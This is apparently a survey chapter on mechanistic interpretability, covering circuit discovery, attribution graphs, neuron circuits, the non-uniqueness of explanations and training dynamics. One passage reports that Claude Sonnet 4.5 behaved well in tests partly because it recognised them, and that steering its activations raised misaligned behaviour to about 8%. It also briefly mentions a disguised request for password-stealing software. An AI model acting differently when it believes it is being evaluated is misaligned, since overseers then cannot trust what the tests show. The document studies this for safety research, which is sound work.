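The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including the eight backups that take over when the three main heads fail. To test it, the team replaced every other head's activations with their average over the three-name sentences. They used those sentences because an average over the original ones would have retained the information that a name is repeated. The margin between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

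A smaller circuit, without the backups and the two opposing heads, did about as well on this test. The team therefore added a stricter test, also called completeness but different from Arora's score, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly no matter which of the circuit's heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for random subsets and for whole groups of similar heads. But when the team searched for the worst subset, they found one for which the circuit's margin and the full model's differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original margin. So parts of the model outside the circuit can contribute a lot to performance when certain heads are missing.

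Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. Since it works by detecting a repeated name, the model should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the model rated the wrong name, "John", more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so added text alone did not cause the errors. The team admits that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The heads from step 2 also attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

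The circuit contains no MLP neurons. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model fail at the task. The MLPs therefore do something necessary that the circuit leaves out.

The circuit is now so well known that a language model can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by OpenAI's GPT-5 that wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang's team at Redwood Research. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling it.

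### Attribution graphs

Wang's team explained an average over many sentences of one type, and their nodes were whole attention heads. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains a single answer and uses features as nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The result is an attribution graph, which takes six steps to make:

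1. Build a replacement model. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million dictionary entries to stand in for Haiku's MLPs. About 235 entries are active on each token. The replacement is far from perfect. In a smaller 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original in about half of a set of harder cases.
2. Freeze the attention. The team runs the real model on the prompt and copies its attention weights, along with the divisors from its rescaling steps. With these fixed, the effect of one dictionary entry on the total input of a later one is linear.
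3. Add the errors. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's output, an error node makes up the difference. The replacement now matches the real model exactly on this prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace where they come from.
4. Draw the graph. It has a node for each active entry, input token, error and likely output token.
5. Prune it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The team keeps those with the most influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
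6. Group the nodes. Researchers combine entries that play similar roles by hand, for example several that respond to different aspects of Texas.

The strength of a connection in step 4 is the activation $a_s$ of the source entry times a weight $w_{s \to t}$, and the total input of an entry is the sum of its connections:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose an entry that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from entries for Texas, 1.5 from entries for capitals and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4.0, and an eighth of that is unexplained. Ameisen's team calculates a similar share for whole graphs and also calls it completeness, so the word has three meanings in research on circuits.

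### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph has two routes to this answer. In one, the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. Entries for Dallas activate entries for Texas, which promote "Austin" together with entries for naming a capital. The other route is a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", which fits the model having memorized that the two go together in such sentences.

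A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by setting groups of entries to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the entries for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

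They then asked the same question with Oakland instead of Dallas and found the entries for California. When they inhibited the Texas entries in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step matters, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes worked only with a stronger intervention.

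Such experiments are not always independent tests of a graph, because their design guarantees that some entries will respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. Ameisen's team also froze the attention weights during the experiments and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Across many pairs of entries, the graph's predicted influence of one entry on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second entry of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

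### How Haiku adds two numbers

Ameisen's team also studied how Haiku answers 36 + 59. Their graph shows parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. Entries late in the model combine these into 95. This method is quite different from that of the networks that turn numbers into angles, although researchers have found circular representations of numbers in large models too.

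The path for the last digit includes an entry that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This covers only one pair of last digits whose sum ends in 5. No entry can detect all such pairs in one step, because an entry is active when its input is positive, and its input is a sum of one term for each number. If an entry is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for both are positive. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the entry is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, as it did for exclusive or.

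Even in this simple case, an explanation that fit one experiment failed in the next. When the team suppressed the entries for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 and kept the 8 of 18. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have led to 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The team could also check their descriptions of arithmetic by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled entries by reading the texts that activate them, and the check revealed many mistakes. For example, they had labelled the entry for 6 and 9 as an entry for any sum that ends in 5. Most behaviours of a language model can't be tested this completely.

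### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a scientist who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may well get no explanation. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually see the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting time spent on experiments.

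The most important gap is attention. The team copies the attention weights from the real model, so a graph cannot show why a head attended to one position and not another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows the obvious part, that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found the right token to copy. The older work on induction heads explained this better. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly leads back to option B without showing how the model picked it.

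Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a partial solution. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions depends on the stream at both. If dictionary entries with directions $f_i$ and activations $a_i$ make up the stream at the position where the head is working, and $g_j$ and $b_j$ do the same for the position it might attend to, the score is

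$$x\,W_{QK}\,x'^{\top} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i\,W_{QK}\,g_j^{\top}\big)$$

plus terms for errors and constants. Each term belongs to one pair of entries, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. With 100 active entries at each position there are 10,000 pairs.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Reducing the entries for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", only where these heads read them, made the model predict common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to positions where entries for "correct answer" were active. The team confirmed this by weakening those entries on option B and adding them to the other options.

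This still does not fully explain where a head attends, because softmax makes the positions compete for attention. A position may get most of the attention only because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand. The new method also replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so connections that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for one prompt. Self-repair again made interventions less effective. The team had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to change the model's answer, but on fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from adjusting.

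Ameisen and colleagues describe several other gaps:

- Error nodes can hide everything. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at those tokens were errors. The team could not trace why the model refused.
- A graph contains only active entries, but an inactive one may be the reason for an answer. In Haiku, entries for "can't answer" are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident false answer does not show that something switched off the refusal, unless researchers already suspect this and add the inactive entries.
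- The entries are often too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single entry was active for all of them.

The last problem makes it hard to generalize from one graph. Two prompts may use the same mechanism through different entries, so researchers who compare the two graphs could conclude that the mechanisms differ.

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, which lets other groups check and build on this work (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

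### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, and every dictionary reconstructs the model's activations with some error. Arora's team tested whether plain neurons would work as well. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

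Earlier studies had found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of dictionary entries. Arora and colleagues point out that those studies had measured the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The neurons' output weights turn activations into output in a step called the down-projection. Suppose a single neuron matters, with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and so on. It adds 0.6, −0.2, 0.8 and so on to the output, changing almost every number there. A circuit made of output numbers needs thousands of nodes to include this contribution, compared with one node in a circuit made of activations.

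Using the MLP's activations instead of its output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The team suggests that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This would favor lining up useful information with individual neurons, but not with the individual numbers in the MLP's output.

The circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of dictionary entries. The team had ranked the nodes with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between a node's two values. This corrects some of the errors from using a single slope. For the earlier function $1 - e^{-5x}$, where a single slope gave an estimate about thirty times too small, ten points recover 77% of the true change. But integrated gradients is slow and can be noisy in deep networks, so the team switched to RelP, which freezes the attention weights and the other non-linear parts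 and then needs only one backward pass. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and dictionary entries closed.

Two hundred neurons is a small number for a model with about 459,000, but the task is narrow. The team evaluated the circuits on 40 new examples for each of four simple sentence patterns. Reducing the number of connections is much harder than reducing the number of neurons. Among the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed around 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Since RelP freezes the attention weights, these circuits leave out how those weights are computed, as attribution graphs also do.

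Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey's team had found in Haiku. The agreement is striking because the model and the kind of node are both different, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew the six groups when they chose the 23 neurons. The interventions are more convincing. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states, and suppressing each of the six groups in turn changed the top answer in five cases. In a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron for naming capitals switched most answers from the capital to the state.

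Ameisen's team had reported that transcoders were clearly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by how active they were, without testing them with the slope-based tracing used for transcoders. The objection seems fair, since a weakly active neuron can have a large effect on the answer. Neither method gives a description that people can easily understand. Arora's team says that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to understand easily, and is working on ways to group and describe them automatically.

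### The aims of the large teams

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their goal was to reverse engineer how models work. Since then, Google DeepMind has stopped treating complete explanation as its main goal, and Anthropic has put more weight on practical uses.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. In one such task, some researchers give a model a secret aim and others try to discover it. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as asking the model or training a probe, and using complicated ones only if those fail.

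It gives several reasons. Progress toward complete explanations had been disappointing. Dictionaries still had large, persistent errors, and self-repair made it hard to learn from ablations. Models built to be interpretable seemed unlikely to become cheap enough for commercial use. Models had also started to do things worth studying directly, often over long chains of reasoning that circuit methods handle badly.

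The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model was much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that did not, and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not do better than this simple subtraction. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that aiming for near-complete understanding had been of no use here. According to the post, it is difficult in such experiments to show that the model behaves differently because it no longer treats the situation as a test, and not because the subtraction disturbed something else.

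DeepMind's team calls reverse engineering models one bet among several and does not think that others should stop trying. It wants to judge this work by what it achieves on tasks. A scientist can accept that standard without sharing the team's goals, because a proxy task can also test a prediction that follows from an explanation. Wang's test with two repeated names would be such a task.

Anthropic says it increasingly uses its methods to understand why real models behave as they do. In its view, techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language, such as natural language autoencoders, make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

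This kind of work is more useful for detecting problems in a model than for evaluating claims about how the model reaches its answers, such as the claim that it understands other people's beliefs the way humans do.

Several people have objected to DeepMind's reasoning. One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that focusing on impact and results within ten years steers researchers away from fundamental discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. He also warns that when a model translates activations into text, the thoughts described in that text may be made up.

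*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on the pragmatic approach, so it is also a small field. Some research still aims at fuller accounts, mostly by making the problem easier. Gao's team at OpenAI builds models with very few connections, and Hadad's team proves that circuits are correct in small image classifiers. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata claims, that would remove one of the obstacles that DeepMind's team listed. Researchers would still have to work out how the neurons interact and what determines where attention heads attend.

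## When several explanations fit the same network

Wang's team described a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". Their tests showed that this circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, but they didn't rule out that another circuit could pass the same tests. Similarly, brain recordings can fit several explanations of what the brain is doing, and neuroscientists can't look up the right one. In 2017, two researchers therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, whose workings were already known.

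### Brain-research methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, so they could record and change anything in it. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what each one is for. Jonas and Kording treated the start of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

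"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effect of removing each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time, on whether three video games would start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game from starting. The other 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few stopped only Donkey Kong. Those few aren't specific to Donkey Kong, because they belong to parts such as adders, which a game may or may not need while it starts.

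Other methods also gave tidy results. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, though they had nothing directly to do with brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording split the activity of the whole chip into six components, some followed the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but nobody could learn from them that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit.

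Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more would not have helped. But their study does not show that such systems cannot be understood, and they give most of the reasons themselves. A brain differs from a chip in many ways, and they recorded the chip only while it started three games. They think removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who suspected it contained an adder might have found one. Interpretability researchers isolate one behaviour, usually with pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, so the criticism applies to them less directly.

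Several explanations can still fit the same network when a study stops at finding the important parts. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) says that many studies of language models stop there. It compares this with research on speech, in which neuroscientists had long known which brain areas were involved but understood what each one does only after theorists had proposed the steps of the computation.

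### Identifiability

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if data could in principle determine it. Suppose $y = (a+b)\,x$. Measurements can show that $a + b$ is 5, but no amount of measurement can distinguish $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ from $a = 1$ and $b = 4$. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

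An engineer often doesn't need to choose between several explanations of the same network. To change a model's answer, the engineer needs an intervention that works, and it doesn't matter if another works equally well. Removing a dangerous ability is different, because the engineer needs to know whether the model has another route to it. A scientist who offers a model as a theory of how people keep track of beliefs is also making a claim about the steps involved. If a different algorithm passes all the same tests, the tests don't support the theory over its rival.

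Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Science usually needs explanatory faithfulness. But Méloux's experiments show that even matching the steps doesn't guarantee a single explanation.

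### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux's team used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. Their main example, trained to compute exclusive or, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

Researchers often find a circuit first and then work out what its parts mean. To test this approach, the team ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates by deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. They accepted an interpretation if the logic, applied to these zeros and ones, always gave the same result as the network. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average.

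A small network shows how this can happen. Take the two neurons that computed exclusive or earlier, add a third that is active only when both inputs are off, and change the output weights:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$
$$y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 h_1 - \tfrac32 h_2 - \tfrac12 h_3$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ | $h_1$ as OR | $h_1$ as AND |
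|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", $h_1$ is an OR gate, and the network computes "at least one input, but not both". If only 2 counts as "on", $h_1$ is an AND gate, and the network computes "not both, and not neither". Both readings fit every row. Changing $h_1$ by hand does not show which is right, because going from 0 to 1 changes the output exactly as much as going from 1 to 2. In the earlier network without $h_3$, only the OR reading worked.

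Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team counted 56 ways to build exclusive or from AND, OR and NOT within the network's depth, and tested two of them. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the algorithm's intermediate steps. They then gave a step the value it has on another input, made the matching change in the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still agreed. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that gave perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm.

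This network with six hidden neurons has 45,702 explanations that pass the tests, most of them incompatible with one another. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 for those with five, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts because the team skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, with the number falling as gates were added, up to about four. Language models also use the same parts for many tasks, so they might have fewer interpretations for the same reason, but the experiments used at most six gates.

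Listing every candidate is impossible in larger networks, so the team examined only the last few layers of a network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in those layers, any of which could complete any working circuit from the earlier layers.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the restriction to logic gates. In the example above, $h_1$ is best described as counting the inputs that are on, and both gates simplify this. But researchers simplify in the same way when they label a group of neurons in a language model "Texas". Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

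### Different circuits in one language model

In pretrained language models, researchers can't list all the explanations, but they can look for a second one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output. The team used gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, set the rest to zero, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found this way, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, all shared 11 connections.

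Chen's team concludes that several mechanisms for the task operate side by side in the normal model, but their own results cast doubt on this. Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either those 96 are essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In both cases, the second circuit is not an independent replacement for the first.

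Their smallest circuit has three connections and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. It leads from the input through the first MLP to one late attention head, and then to the output. Wang's team had found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the small circuit, the head receives nothing that would make it prefer one position to another, so it should attend to all of them equally and lower the repeated name's score twice. That probably explains the high accuracy, but the circuit leaves out the heads that Wang's team found writing "Mary" to the output. A circuit can therefore score well on a task by using a shortcut that differs from the model's main method.

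*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the result depends on the analyst. It ran circuit searches on the same model and task with 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, such as the search method and what replaced the removed parts. More than half returned no circuit. A fixed program summarized each of the 7,561 circuits found in a short statement of which layers contribute most and how many parts are involved. The most common statement (41%) named many parts in the early layers, and the next (28%) named a few parts in the late layers. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time.

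Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random sets of connections, so the circuits carry some information. The study also includes many poor circuits. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about half the time. Disagreement among circuits that don't work isn't evidence that several good explanations exist.

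Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. On a copying task, in which "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D", the search for circuits seems to find one mechanism with varying additions. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. But the connections that appeared for only one kind of token helped almost as much with the other kinds, and random connections hardly helped. Connections found for at least three of the five sets of tokens were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model. The connections found for every set included many of the previous-token and induction heads known from earlier work.

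Makou's team added connections one set at a time and usually replaced the values of those left out with values from other texts. Chen's team penalised overlap between circuits and set the left-out connections to zero. Whether the circuits share a common core may depend on these choices as well as on the task. But even without the penalty, Chen's twenty circuits shared only 20 connections.

### All the subsets of twelve neurons

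In an experiment from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random ones from the same layers does not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such an effect needs, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons so that a computer could test all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of each group.

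The first experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capitals with two possible answers. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right and the wrong answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect held on new questions. These results meet the usual standards for concluding that the neurons help the model recall capitals, but the margin hardly moved when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they have on other capital questions. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The model needs this constant signal, but there was no sign that it carries information about particular capitals.

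The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), which made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The method worked for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B, and never with random neurons. The effect carried over to other wordings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions. Part of it was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also substantially reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the first-step answer.

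Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs confirmation.

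Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons reverse the answer, so the group can be split into three separate sets that each do so. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight overlap. The effects in the experiment were close to additive, so the number of "different circuits" partly reflects how unsure the model was rather than how many mechanisms it has.

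### Planted circuits, controls and new predictions

One defence is to test methods on networks whose circuit is known. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers then check whether their method recovers the program. Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume a single right answer, so they fail a method that returns a different working circuit. Planted circuits may also be neater than learned ones. These tests are still the most direct way to catch a method that finds structure where there is none, and Jonas and Kording recommend their chip for the same purpose.

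In a variant, Makou's team trained small transformers on two rules (copying from the text or answering from memory) and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts of the network. Their method found different circuits in these models. This makes it more believable that their other circuits do behave similarly, rather than the test being unable to detect differences.

Random baselines rule out effects that any group of the same size would have, but they are not enough. In Yavuz's first experiment, it took a comparison with values from other questions to reveal the problem with the constant neurons.

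Predictions about new inputs can separate explanations that agree on the old ones. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers but predict different scores when the two numbers are far apart, so Zhong's team could distinguish them. In the AND and OR example, inputs of 0 and 1 can't separate the explanations this way. An input of ½ would help, since $h_1$ would then take values between the ones the gates allow for, and neither gate defines what should happen there.

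### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When the evidence does not settle which theory is right, scientists often prefer the simpler one. *Evaluating Explanations* lists simplicity among the explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It mentions two published explanations of the same small model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other, leaving researchers without a clear reason to prefer either.

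Simplicity has several measures, and they can disagree. One can count the parts that an explanation names, measure the length of its description, or take the length of the shortest program that generates it. In the case of sparse autoencoders, using description length in place of the number of active entries avoided unwanted feature splitting. Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ has it if no small change improves

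$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures its complexity. Say an explanation is wrong about one sentence in 100, to which it had given a probability of 1%. In bits, that failure costs $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. Adding "except for sentence 37" removes the failure, but naming one sentence out of 100 also takes 6.6 bits, and the word "except" costs extra. A rule that corrects ten failures at once is worth adding. This penalises explanations that someone has patched to fit each new result.

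An explanation is also better if it accounts for several behaviours with the same parts, which is called unification. Explanations based on induction heads do this, because those heads help with many tasks. Unification also answers part of the criticism of the chip study, where each game seemed to need its own transistors to anyone who didn't know about the chip's adders.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. It could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why we should reject an entirely different account because it has one more node. Training also doesn't optimize for the algorithm that is shortest in human notation. Simplicity is a reason to test one explanation first, but it is weak evidence that the network works that way.

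### True without being unique

The strongest reply is that an explanation can be true without being the only true one. Physicists can describe the same pendulum with forces or with energies, and both give the right motion. Chen and colleagues also maintain that the circuits they find are meaningful, although none is the unique mechanism.

This is right for claims about what is sufficient. In the capped sum from earlier, "$a$ alone produces the output" and "$b$ alone produces the output" are both true. The mistake is to conclude that "the network uses $a$", which suggests that it doesn't use $b$. Similarly, Yavuz's neurons can turn "Scar" into "Simba", even though other neurons can do it too.

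The reply does not help with explanations that contradict each other. A neuron can't be both an OR gate and an AND gate in the same sense, and a circuit can't be mostly in the early layers and mostly in the late layers. When explanations conflict like this, at least one is wrong, or both are rough versions of a third. A scientist who wants to learn an algorithm from a model has to find out which is the case, but someone who only wants to steer the model may not care.

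### Questions to ask of a published circuit

- What replaced the removed parts? The neurons for capitals seemed important when Yavuz set them to zero, and irrelevant when they received values from other questions.
- Which connections stayed on during the test? Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a chosen part, even if the circuit includes only one. Makou's team found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
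- Do other reasonable settings lead to the same claim? Mahale suggests that researchers list the settings a competent analyst could defend, and report what share of them agree. For GPT-2 and the two names, the most common claim reached only 41%.
- Did anyone look for a second circuit, and what happens when the first is removed from the full model? Chen's two circuits both looked complete in isolation, but the model failed without the first.
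- How sure was the model of its answer? With a small margin, many unrelated groups of neurons can reverse it.
- What does each part compute, and which other readings did the researchers rule out? Knowing that Donkey Kong needs a transistor did not reveal the adder, and a neuron that fits OR may fit AND equally well.
- Did the explanation predict something new, preferably a mistake? Chen's three-connection circuit usually gives the right name, so only cases where its shortcut and the model's method give different answers can expose it.

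## How representations form during training

Even if a circuit passes every available test, we still don't know why the network has it. Geva's team studied how a trained model, given "Beats Music is owned by", builds up a representation of the company from layer to layer while its parameters stay fixed. A separate question is how training produced parameters that make the early layers add facts about a company at the position of its name.

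A model can learn the steps of factual recall in the opposite order from the one in which it carries them out. In Geva's account, early layers first add information about the subject, and upper layers then extract the answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which models learned new facts during further training. The middle and deeper layers first learned to extract the fact, and the lower layers later learned to add information about the subject.

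### Why training is hard to follow

Each slope in the training rule assumes that the other parameters stay put, but in fact they all move at once.

The effect of a training example also depends on the network's current weights, and so on the examples that came before it. Suppose we train the two-weight network from earlier, $y = v\,w\,x$, on an example with $x = 1$ and a target of 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. If $v$ starts at 0 and $w$ at 1, the slope for $w$ is zero, so the first step raises $v$ to 0.1 and leaves $w$ unchanged. A second step on the same example raises $v$ to 0.19 and $w$ to 1.009.

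Researchers can follow these changes if they have the parameters from many points in training, called checkpoints, but few developers publish them. The Pythia models come with 154 checkpoints each. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 because it was apparently the best open model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families with published checkpoints. The largest model it studies has 13 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

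### Sudden generalization and the gradual change beneath it

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition. It memorized its training questions long before its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%, which happened after about 10,000 passes through the training questions (epochs). Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

The team already knew that the finished network adds numbers as angles, using five frequencies, so they could check earlier versions for the same method. They used two measures:

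- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves that the algorithm needs, at those five frequencies, remain in the scores. It falls as the network gets better at adding angles.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those waves are missing. It stays low if the network has memorized the answers, and rises once the network depends on the angles.

| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
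|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Training loss and excluded loss fell, and test loss stayed high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss hardly moved |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss dropped suddenly, and the weights shrank sharply |

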